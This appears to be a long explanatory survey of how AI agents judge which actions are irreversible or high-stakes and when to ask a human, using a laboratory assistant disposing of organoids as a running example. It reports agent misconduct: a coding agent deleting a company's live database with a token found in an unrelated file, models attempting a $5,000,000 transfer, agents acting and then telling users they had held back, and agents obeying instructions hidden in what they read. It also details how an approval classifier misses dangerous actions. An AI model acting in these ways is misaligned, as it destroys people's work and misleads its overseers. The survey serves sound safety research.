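AI systems helped Waghmare and Sufi draft the registry. To check it, Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of those ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The 51% match rate is not a measure of accuracy because the check was not independent. Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them.

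The registry listed 31 tools as restorable (R1), but only one kept that rating in the review. Sufi moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4, and under the default settings an agent would have to ask before using any of these 30. The disagreements came partly from different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might see the change. So a laboratory that lets its assistant use "restorable" tools freely should check these assumptions for its own setup.

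The protocol also has its own labels, which a tool's maker can use to mark the tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi could compare these labels with the registry for 481 tools, and found that the two differed for 118 of them. For 20 tools, the maker's labels would have let the agent go ahead where the registry required approval, and for 41 the reverse was true.

### Replaying recorded runs

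To see how often the classes would make an agent stop, Waghmare and Sufi applied them to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on two public benchmarks. In 949 of these runs, an attacker hid instructions in material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of them, and Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of those 47. The other 1,209 runs contained no attack.

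Their main version adds a session guard. Once the agent has read any data, the guard raises to R4 every call that could send data outside, unless the destination is on an approved list. They compared it with a rule that requires confirmation before every call that changes something, and with one that requires confirmation only for high-severity calls.

| Rule | Approvals requested in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions stopped, out of 29 |
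|---|---|---|
| High severity only | 1,087 | 9 |
| Any change | 1,895 | 18 |
| Classes with session guard | 1,904 | 29 |
| The same, treating web visits as ordinary reading | 1,891 | 18 |

The session guard stopped the 11 extra attacks only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak, since an agent can send out secrets in the address it requests. That gain came from tracking where data could go. Without this feature, the five classes stopped the same number of attacks as the simple rule about changes, with four fewer approvals. Evidently, nearly every change in these tasks was hard enough to undo that it needed approval.

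The 1,904 approvals average about 1.6 per harmless run, or roughly one for every five calls. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without requesting approval. Saving copies of files first would have removed only one approval from the harmless runs. These figures are projections from old recordings in which nobody refused anything. A refusal might have changed what the agent did next.

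These results are weak evidence about moral questions, but they are somewhat relevant to situations that an agent doesn't recognise as new. An agent following hidden instructions may notice nothing unusual about the call it is about to make, but a trigger based on what the call does can still fire, as it did in all 29 cases here.

### When undoing destroys someone else's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether standard ways of undoing an action work. In one test, an agent edited a text file, and in some versions a colleague then edited it too. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original file exactly, but erased the colleague's work every time. A more careful method compared all three versions and removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

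Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, had a similar problem. The documented way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes) moves the project back by one commit. If a colleague had committed after the agent, this removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. It also failed to restore everything when the agent had committed in the middle of merging two versions.

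In SQLite, a widely used database program, the agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table then returned the database to exactly its original state, but also deleted the colleague's row.

The database test succeeded by the planning definition, since π[a[s]] = s. But when other people have been working in the meantime, the agent should aim for the state that would exist now if it had never acted, with everyone else's work still in it. Restoring s instead is the same mistake that made Krakovna and colleagues' agent take the sushi off the belt. Undoing also becomes riskier over time, as more people build on what the agent did. If a researcher has started an experiment with the dishes the assistant moved, moving them back may do more damage than the original move.

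### A second taxonomy

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes to study what happens when a user changes their mind halfway through a task: idempotent (the action only reads), reversible (the agent can undo it exactly), compensable (the agent can make up for it acceptably) and irreversible. The paper distinguishes the agent's working memory, which the agent can always discard, from its effects on the world. An agent cannot unsend an email however well it plans, so how far it can adapt to new instructions depends on which actions it has already taken.

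They also define a reversibility ratio,

ρ(T) = (number of idempotent or reversible tools) / (number of tools available for task T).

They argue that an agent that takes n actions should expect at least (1 − ρ)n of them to have effects it cannot undo without some loss, but this follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. For example, giving the agent an incinerator that it never uses lowers ρ, but the agent takes no more irreversible actions than before.

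When new instructions arrive, their method finds the earliest action that conflicts with them and cannot simply be undone, goes back to just before it, and compensates for the damage as far as possible. They tested this in 1,008 simulated runs with DeepSeek-V3, on tasks such as planning an event, and a second model scored the results from 1 to 5. Their method scored 3.07, much the same as starting again (3.17), but it discarded fewer than 1 completed action per run, while starting again discarded about 11. Carrying on without undoing anything scored 2.78.

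Discovering a moral question late is like receiving new instructions in the middle of a task. If a researcher notices in the third week that some of the dishes contain organoids, the assistant can change its plans for the dishes it has moved or relabelled, but not for the ones it has destroyed.

The two taxonomies classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put deliberately sending content to outsiders in R4 because nobody can make the recipient forget it. Both are right about what happens to the message, but they differ on whether a correction is good enough. For a routine order to a supplier, a correction is usually enough, and the loss L in the referral condition is small. If the assistant emails a tissue donor's genetic data to the wrong person, a correction undoes almost none of the harm.

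### What every test has to assume

So far, each dish has had its own number. Suppose instead that the inventory records only that slot 14 holds "cell culture, human". The assistant could then incinerate the organoids, thaw a vial of skin cells and put the new dish in slot 14. The inventory would look the same as before, so the disposal would count as reversible by the planning definition. A network trained on the order of events would make the same mistake, because the records would show slot 14 going from full to empty and back many times.

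Numbering the dishes solves this problem, even if nobody knows what is special about any of them. But someone still has to decide which differences between states count. If the description is too coarse, the assistant can treat a destroyed organoid as replaceable, and if it is too fine, no action counts as reversible, which was Sunstein's objection to rules about irreversible actions. In their Git tests, Waghmare and Sufi had to leave out timestamps and the internal log of changes because otherwise no recovery could have counted as exact. Whichever facts are recorded, the test will also miss any experience that leaves no trace in them.

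Any test that looks only at files and objects will miss disclosure. The assistant can delete a message from a public channel, but people may already have read it. *L3M* has a separate category for cases where the agent can restore its own state but other people may already have seen the effect. These cases are hard to separate in practice. For example, changing a shared calendar may notify ten people. Waghmare and Sufi currently ignore such incidental notifications and rate only the change itself. If any observation by an outsider counted as disclosure, far more of the assistant's work would need approval.

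Whether an action can be undone also depends on backups, and many agents have no useful ones. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory over long periods, describes rollback as the rarest capability among the systems it covers. Even fewer systems can undo effects outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on who is acting. If only a technician can open the freezer that holds the spare samples, the laboratory can replace a lost sample but the assistant alone cannot. Waghmare and Sufi would put that case in R3. Giving the assistant access to the freezer would make recovery easier, but it would also let the assistant damage the spares.

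Finally, many actions are reversible only for a while. If the laboratory burns its waste on Thursdays, a dish that the assistant throws away on Monday can be recovered for three days. Zhai and colleagues recommend designing work so that irreversible steps come late. A laboratory could do this by having its assistant keep unwanted dishes on a holding shelf for a week before throwing them away. People would then have time to object without having to approve each disposal. But unfed organoids may die before anyone looks at them, so the assistant would have to keep feeding them during that week.

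## How an agent can judge which actions are high-stakes

Throwing away a used pipette tip is as permanent as incinerating the last of a dead patient's tissue, but the laboratory assistant needs to ask only about the tissue, because more is at stake. In the referral condition, the stakes are written as L, the loss if the action turns out to be wrong. An agent has to estimate L before it acts, often from little more than the command it is about to run. Developers can give it a list of serious action types or have a second model grade each action. Researchers have also tried to measure how much an action changes what the agent could do afterwards, which doesn't require anyone to list what is valuable.

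### Lists of action types

An agent with a list of high-stakes actions checks the type of action it is about to take against the list, perhaps along with details such as the amount or the recipient, and refers the action to a human if it matches. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, listed side effects to control, including spending money, sending emails, deleting files, changing outside documents, sending sensitive data through a tool, widening access permissions and delegating to another agent. The last entry was generating any text at all, since that uses the user's time and money.

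An agent that asked about everything on this list would get little done, because the list covers kinds of effects regardless of their size. OpenAI didn't intend it to be used that way, and warned that too many trivial confirmations could get users into the habit of approving everything. It intended the user and the model to agree in advance on a "scope of autonomy", which sets out what the model can use and spend, and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user wants a business trip to London, and the model proposes a total budget of $4,000 before booking anything. After that, it can buy the tickets without asking about each one.

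A budget works well for money because every purchase has a price, but old emails don't have one. For emails, the October 2025 version recommended a safer action. When a user asks the model to delete six months of promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. The model then doesn't need to know which emails matter, because L is low for archiving any of them. Keeping unwanted dishes on a holding shelf for a week works the same way.

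OpenAI published a revised Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, and the new version puts more weight on five general values. It still covers when a model should ask. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that a model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action is costly. In the new version's example, an agent pays invoices automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed.

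A list of action types would treat those two payments alike, even if it took the amount into account. The agent asks about the second one because the account number has changed since last time, so the example adds a small check for novelty to a rule about high-stakes actions. The agent can detect the change because its records include the account number. The assistant would have no similar reason to ask about the organoids, because its inventory doesn't record what kind of tissue a dish contains.

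The new version also changed who can switch off the rule about side effects. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply when they conflict. Nobody in a conversation can override a root-level rule, but a user can explicitly override a user-level one. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the rule about side effects moved from the root level to the user level. This may make little practical difference, because users could already agree to a wide scope. But a user's permission is a poor reason to skip a referral when somebody else would bear the loss, for example if a researcher tells the assistant to clear a shelf she shares with a colleague.

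One rule that stayed at the root level is that a model should treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Without this rule, an agent that decided it was being tested could set L to zero for everything.

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's counterpart to the Model Spec, gives a general principle for everyday tool calls instead of a list. It asks Claude to be especially careful before destructive actions, because waiting for a person is usually most worthwhile then. Anthropic puts its more detailed rules in its products.

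A fixed list of high-stakes actions is easy to check and makes it hard for an agent to argue for an exception, but it is crude. An entry such as "deleting files" covers both a temporary file and the only copy of a thesis. If the list matches only command names, an agent can delete the thesis by running a script that the list doesn't cover.

### A model that grades each action

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user by default before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a second model makes most of these approval decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as of March 2026, when the second model was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

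Most actions never reach the second model. Claude Code can read and search files freely, since that changes nothing, and can use any tools the user has specifically allowed. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review those changes through version control. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the second model, which acts as a classifier.

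Some users had given Claude Code permission to run any Python script. Auto mode suspends permissions like this because the commands that could do the most damage would otherwise never reach the classifier.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes tool results, since attackers can hide instructions in them. The classifier evaluates what an action would actually do. Writing and running a script that deletes files counts as deleting files, and a chain of commands counts as a single action.

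Next, the classifier compares the action with more than twenty rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, rely on something the agent has no reason to trust, or bypass review and affect other people's work. It checks a short list of exceptions, such as installing software already listed in the project's requirements, and then considers whether the user authorised the action. An action is not authorised just because it helps with the user's goal. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this, because the job might have belonged to someone else.

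The classifier decides in up to two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no without written reasoning, and Anthropic tuned it to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on real tool calls by its employees, on real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

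| | Harmless calls blocked, out of 10,000 real calls | Overeager actions let through, out of 52 real cases | Data leaks let through, out of 1,000 artificial cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 810 false alarms from every 10,000 harmless calls, but it also lets through about 10 more of every 100 overeager actions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common such actions are. If there are 10 for every 10,000 harmless calls, the second stage lets through about one more of them for every 810 false alarms it removes. Suppose a person would otherwise have to deal with each false alarm and would always decide correctly. The second stage is then worth having as long as letting that one action through is less than about 780 times as bad as having the person deal with one false alarm. A laboratory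 with irreplaceable samples might therefore use only the first stage for disposals and have a person read whatever it blocks.

The 17% is a rough estimate because it represents about 9 cases out of only 52, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

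In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request, a set of code changes proposed for a project, and the agent might then try to overwrite the project's saved history. The classifier identifies this as destructive but treats the request to clean up as permission. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every wording it tried did more harm than good.

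In terms of the referral condition, the classifier estimated L reasonably well but set p, the chance that the action is wrong, far too low. A blanket rule avoids this error because it never lowers p on the basis of what the user seems to want. If a researcher tells the laboratory assistant to make room in the incubator, a blanket rule still makes the assistant ask before it incinerates the oldest dishes. But the assistant would also ask if she had told it exactly which dishes to incinerate. Anthropic tried something similar with a version of the classifier that received only the tool calls, not the user's messages. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

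When Anthropic's auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task. It involves the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and if no user is available, it ends the session. Most false alarms therefore require only a retry, but a person may never hear about the blocked action. If the classifier blocked the disposal of the organoids, the assistant might move them to a spare incubator and carry on, and the researchers would not learn that there was a decision to make.

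Anthropic recommends auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise let the agent run without any checks, and does not consider it a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before its always-on agents act. These agents follow both general rules about taking action and rules written by the user.

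### Measuring stakes without a list of values

The block rules contain a good deal of human judgement about what counts as serious harm. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, tried to avoid relying on that judgement. They used the attainable utility measure that Krakovna and colleagues tested alongside relative reachability. It measures how well the agent could still pursue a range of other goals, rather than which states it could still reach.

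The designer gives the agent n extra goals that have nothing to do with its task. Let Q_i(s, a) be how well the agent can expect to do on goal i if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as it can. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing for one step. The penalty for an action is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

The designer divides the penalty by the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅) so that the result doesn't depend on the units of the goals. The agent then maximises its ordinary reward minus λ times the scaled penalty, where a larger λ makes it more cautious.

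Suppose the laboratory assistant has three extra goals, and can estimate how well it would do on each after three possible actions.

| Extra goal | Do nothing | Incinerate the shelf | Move one dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph many dishes next week | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Grow a new culture | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Empty the incubator quickly | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Scaled penalty | 0 | 0.72 | 0.01 |

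The three differences for incinerating the shelf are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.5. They add up to 1.3, and dividing by 1.8 gives a scaled penalty of 0.72. The only difference for moving one dish is 0.02. If the assistant referred every action with a scaled penalty above 0.1, it would ask before incinerating the shelf but not before moving the dish. None of the three goals is about organoids or about avoiding destruction.

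Almost half of the penalty for incineration comes from goals that became easier to achieve. Relative reachability ignores such improvements, but attainable utility counts them, so attainable utility also penalises actions that greatly increase the agent's power. This could be useful for referral, since people may want to know when an agent gives itself access to more equipment, even if nothing has been lost yet.

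Turner and colleagues found that the extra goals could be random. In small grid worlds, agents that preserved their ability to pursue such goals still did their tasks and behaved conservatively. This can work partly because breaking something or getting stuck tends to affect many goals at once. Later in 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli's *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested the approach in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to fixed rules. A single random goal was enough for the agent to complete its task while avoiding many side effects.

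Neither paper tested an agent that sends emails or runs commands. Someone would need to estimate how well such an agent could pursue each extra goal after every proposed tool call, and those estimates would be hard to check.

A more basic difficulty is that the measure depends on the agent's own abilities, so it can miss serious harms and flag minor ones. If the assistant emails a donor's genetic data to the wrong person, it can still photograph dishes and grow cultures as well as before, so the penalty is close to zero. If it cancels its own login to a supplier's website, the penalty may be large even though a researcher could restore the login in a minute. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has raised the related problem that an agent could build a very powerful second agent while keeping its own abilities about the same, which would hardly change the penalty.

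Attainable utility suits physical work better, because there a loss to people often also limits what the agent can do next. Even there, its extra goals are defined in the agent's own concepts, so they cannot make a dish of organoids count for more than a dish of skin cells.

### Whether models weigh stakes unprompted

Developers would need lists and classifiers less if models already became more careful when more was at stake. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 language models hold back when they should. The benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. Each pair has a task the agent should carry out and a version with one change that makes going ahead wrong, where the agent should refuse or ask the user a question. In one of these changed versions, a document's own data give its year as 2024, but the official registry lists 2025.

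A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores 0%, and one that chooses at random can expect at most 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. Models were much better at acting when they should (80.6%) than at holding back when they should (59.1%).

Scores in the high-stakes actions category, one of eight, ranged from 6.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 53.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and averaged about 36%. Some failures came from not doing the ordinary task, but even on pairs where a model did it correctly, it held back in the high-stakes version only about half the time on average. Claude Opus 4.7 did best by this measure, at 77.5%. The scores of individual models are rough because each category has fewer than 40 pairs and each model tried every task once.

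Liu and colleagues also found that models did not hold back more reliably on tasks that change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, than on tasks that only ask for information. They should have if they took stakes into account. When models should have held back, they did so in 58.5% of the tasks that change something and 61.8% of the tasks that only ask for information. The share of responses that amounted to a refusal was also almost the same, at 63% and 62%, and seven of the models refused less often when the task would change something.

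This comparison is weaker evidence about large stakes than it might seem, because many changes are trivial. A model could ignore the difference between reading a file and editing one but still hesitate before a large payment. The high-stakes category is a better test of that hesitation, and the models did badly in it. In one task, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000 and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

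Agents often failed for reasons other than missing the problem. In 74% of failures on tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, the agent had already received the information that should have made it stop. In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have held back, it acted and then told the user that it had held back. Several models, for instance, cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A trigger that runs before every tool call could catch such actions in time, regardless of what the model later realised.

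The newest models in the test included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Stronger models may not hold back more reliably. From one generation to the next, the Claude models improved at holding back by 13 percentage points and the Gemini models by 22, but the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at holding back. Across all 17 models, success on one version of a task only weakly predicted success on the other.

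### The PocketOS deletion

An agent can recognise that an action is destructive and still misjudge what it would destroy. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to its founder, Jer Crane, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy used for testing. When it ran into a problem with its credentials, it decided to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, and did so with an access token it found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live data, and the backups stored with it were deleted too. Crane later reported that Railway had recovered the data.

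Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but this one fits a pattern Anthropic describes, in which an agent mistakes a shared resource for a test-only one. If the guess had been right, L would have been small, and going ahead without asking might have been reasonable.

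A list that included deleting storage volumes would have stopped this agent, because a list flags actions by type, regardless of where the agent believes they take effect. Auto mode's rules also cover looking for usable credentials and destroying data. An attainable utility measure would probably have failed, because an agent that believed it was deleting test data would have predicted little change in what it could do afterwards.

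An agent should therefore not lower its estimate of L because it believes something is only a test, unless something outside the agent confirms that belief. PocketOS could have had that confirmation from a token that worked only in staging. A laboratory could make its disposal command accept only dishes that a researcher has marked as test plates, so the assistant has to ask about all the others.

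## Inferring preferences from the existing state of the world

A researcher who labels a dish as a test plate tells the laboratory assistant how to treat it. People never label most of what they care about, but the things they have kept intact, like the vase in Alice's room, are evidence of what matters to them. Shah and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). RLSP takes the state of the world when the robot begins work, s₀, and estimates what Alice must have wanted for the world to end up that way.

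### How the algorithm works

RLSP describes each state by a list of features f(s), such as the number of broken vases. Alice's reward for a state is a weighted sum of its features, θᵀf(s), and the robot has to infer the weights θ. A negative weight on broken vases means she dislikes them.

The algorithm assumes that Alice is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning she takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is roughly the total reward she can expect afterwards. She picks almost at random between two actions that are about equally good, but nearly always takes the better one if it is much better.

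The robot didn't see what Alice did, so it considers every past τ that could have ended in s₀ and adds up the probabilities:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ_τ p(τ | θ).

It then looks for the weights that make s₀ most likely, with a prior that favours weights near zero.

Suppose Alice can reach a door by walking straight ahead, which breaks a vase, or by going around the vase on the left or the right. Either detour reduces her reward by 1. The robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses: she is indifferent to the vase, or breaking it would reduce her reward by 3.

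| Hypothesis | exp(Q), straight through | exp(Q), left | exp(Q), right | Chance that the vase survives one trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is indifferent | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 / 1.74 = 0.42 |
| Alice cares | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.74 / 0.79 = 0.94 |

The robot doesn't know which way she went around, so it counts both. If the vase is intact after one trip, the probability that she cares rises from 50% to 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.42), or 69%. If it is intact after five trips, the probability is 98%.

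With many features, the robot cannot compare every combination of weights, so RLSP improves its guess in small steps, a method called gradient ascent. It averages over the possible pasts, counting the likelier ones more. In a world without chance events, the adjustment for each feature is the amount of it in those pasts minus the amount expected under the current weights. Alice broke no vases in any past that fits the evidence. If the current weight on broken vases is 0, the robot would have expected 0.58 broken vases from one trip, so it lowers the weight. At −3, it would have expected only 0.06, so it lowers the weight much less.

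Finally, the robot adds what it has inferred to the task its designer specified:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec.

A larger λ gives the specified task more weight. Even if the designer rewarded the robot only for reaching the door, the combined reward still includes a penalty for broken vases.

### The gridworld tests

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three other methods in small grid worlds. One pursued only the specified reward, one also penalised any change in the features from s₀, and one used relative reachability, which penalises making other states harder to reach. In these tests, RLSP was given Alice's starting state.

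| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's path | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Toy train | Failed | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Apples | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Batteries, full goal specified | Succeeded | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeded |
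| Batteries, part of the goal missing | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Far-away vase | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that penalised any change broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP inferred that Alice cared about the train being intact but not about its position.

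In the apple world, the designer specified no reward. The basket had started empty and now held two apples, so RLSP inferred that Alice wanted apples in it and began to harvest them. The other methods had no basis for doing so. Shah and colleagues are not sure that RLSP's behavior is desirable, since a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

In the battery world, the train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery, and the supply of batteries is not replenished. Alice wants the train to keep running and the robot to go to a door. When the designer specified only the door, both penalty methods failed because they penalise using up a battery, which the robot must do to keep the train running. One of the two batteries was already gone and the train was running, so RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and its robot delivered the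 other battery.

RLSP also inferred that Alice disliked having batteries around, because that would explain the missing battery almost as well. This did no harm because the only thing to do with a battery in that world was to put it in the train. In a house with a bin, the same mistake might lead the robot to throw batteries away.

RLSP failed when the vase was far from Alice's route but on the robot's. In the worked example, a vase she never passes survives with probability 1 under both hypotheses, so its survival is not evidence for either, and the robot's credence stays at 50%. But RLSP keeps only a single best estimate of each reward weight, and its prior is centred on zero, which means indifference. Without evidence, the vase's weight stayed near zero, and the robot walked through the vase.

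The robot spared the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started and treated every starting point as equally likely. From some of those points, her shortest route would have gone through the vase. In the worked example, if half the starting points were like that, one trip would raise the probability that she cares about the vase to 58%. The robot acted correctly but for a bad reason, because Alice had never been near the vase and its survival was no evidence of her preferences. The underlying mistake is treating a lack of evidence as evidence of indifference. Shah and colleagues also describe a slower, noisier version that estimates the whole range of plausible weights. A robot using it could tell when it had no evidence and ask Alice.

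RLSP also requires the length of time Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little about what she wants. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to leave alone, because the vase seems to have survived for longer. But it underestimates how much she wants apples, since picking only two in 100 steps would suggest she doesn't want them much.

### Deep RLSP

Adding up every possible past is feasible only in a tiny world that the robot fully understands. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah et al., 2021) replaces the full sum with samples. Its algorithm, Deep RLSP, trains one neural network to predict which action led to the current state and another to predict the state before that action. It simulates backwards from s₀ with these networks, then simulates forwards from the states it reaches, with Alice acting on the weights inferred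 so far. If the vase is intact in the backward runs but breaks in the forward runs, the algorithm increases the weight on intact vases.

Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP on simulated bodies. Given ten snapshots of a simulated cheetah running forwards, it learned to run and scored 6,917, about half the 13,236 scored by a cheetah trained on the true reward. A cruder method, which rewarded resemblance to the snapshots without simulating any past, scored 6,245. When the cheetah ran backwards, the cruder method did much better than Deep RLSP (12,829 against 7,917). But the cruder method could not learn to balance on one leg, which Deep RLSP learned fairly well from a single snapshot. These snapshots include the speed of every joint, so they probably contain more information about the goal than a photograph of a tidy room would.

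Deep RLSP also learns its features instead of relying on a designer to list them, but it has to learn them from other data. Lindner and colleagues explain that a single state contains too little information to identify the right features. A network free to invent its own might reward being in s₀. So if the laboratory's features don't distinguish neural tissue from other cultures, inferring preferences from the shelves won't add the distinction.

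### The state of the world as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat the state of the world as something people have chosen, whether or not they thought of it as a choice. In their example, a robot can reach its goal over a paved path or a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too. They write the probability that people leave the world in state s as

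P(s | r) = exp(β R(s)) / Σ_s′ exp(β R(s′)),

where R(s) is the average reward, under r, of the pasts that end in s. The sum covers all the states people could have chosen, and a larger β means that they choose more reliably. RLSP adds up the probabilities of the pasts, while this formula averages their rewards first, so the two can give different answers.

The same formula also covers other evidence, such as a spoken instruction or someone switching the robot off. The robot can then combine all the evidence by multiplying the probabilities, provided the pieces are independent once the reward is fixed.

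Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot may be wrong about which options people had. Suppose an unlabelled vial has been in the laboratory's freezer for six years. If the staff sort through the freezer every year, they have decided six times to keep the vial, which is good evidence that somebody wants it. But if the vial is stuck behind a sheet of ice, it would have survived whether or not anyone wanted it, so its survival is no evidence that anyone does. An assistant that sees only the inventory cannot distinguish the two cases, so it would need to check the freezer's records or ask.

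### What current models can infer

More recent work gives models a record of what a person did. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark of 290 household preferences, such as washing fruit before cutting it. A model receives three recordings of a person's behaviour and then a vague instruction in a new room. In the latest version, GPT-5.5 named the relevant preference 85% of the time when it received the recordings as text, and 50% of the time without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which worked from video, scored 58% with the recordings and 23% without them.

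Without any recordings, GPT-5.5 still scored 82% on preferences about how to handle things and where to put them, but only 19% on the order in which people like to do tasks. A language model can infer from how most people live that Alice probably wants her vase intact, without simulating her past. Evidence from the surroundings is more useful where people's wishes are unusual, as with an old vial that looks worthless.

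Asking also worked much better than inferring. Xu and colleagues counted how many changes each plan needed to match the correct one. For preferences about handling and placement, the correct plans averaged about 16 actions. GPT-5.5's plans needed 6.1 changes when it planned directly from the recordings, 2.4 when it first stated the preference it had inferred, and 0.1 when it was given the true preference. Stating the inferred preference also lets a person correct it. But the tests took place in simulated homes, and they measured how well models infer preferences from watching people, which is easier than inferring them from a room that someone has left.

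### Neglect, unequal power and past wrongs

People do not always leave the world as they want it. Lindner and colleagues mention Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that assumed he had arranged the room to his liking would conclude that he didn't mind the mess.

People also act against their own wishes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. His full ashtray would mislead RLSP in the same way as Bob's room. The paper's model allows for temptation and false beliefs. In one example, a simulated person ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. The model still assigns a 59% probability to the person preferring the café, because one of the doughnut shop visits looks like giving in to temptation on the way to the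 café. But allowing for such mistakes lets more explanations fit the same behaviour, so the robot can infer even less from a single snapshot.

RLSP also assumes that one person shaped the world. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that in reality many people do, each limited by the others' actions. If a senior researcher always takes the best incubator shelf and a student has to use the worst, RLSP would infer that "Alice" likes it that way. The method gives the most weight to the preferences of whoever had the most power to arrange things, and none to those of a being that cannot act. If organoids had interests, the state of the laboratory would not reflect them.

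Past wrongs are harder to deal with, because the inference can be correct and still support something terrible. On a factory farm where the cages are in good repair and the feed arrives on time, a robot would rightly infer that the people in charge want the hens in cages, and it might help keep them there. If Williams is right that most societies are probably committing some moral catastrophe without noticing, people are also putting effort into maintaining it, and a method that learns from their effort will help them.

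These objections matter less if the agent uses its inferences only to decide what to leave alone until a person has considered it. Even then, delay favours whatever already exists and can prolong harm.

### Do existing things deserve special protection?

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite a survey of electricity customers in California who could choose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with very reliable service preferred to keep what they had, and so did 58% of those with much less reliable service. Fewer than 6% of each group wanted what the other group had.

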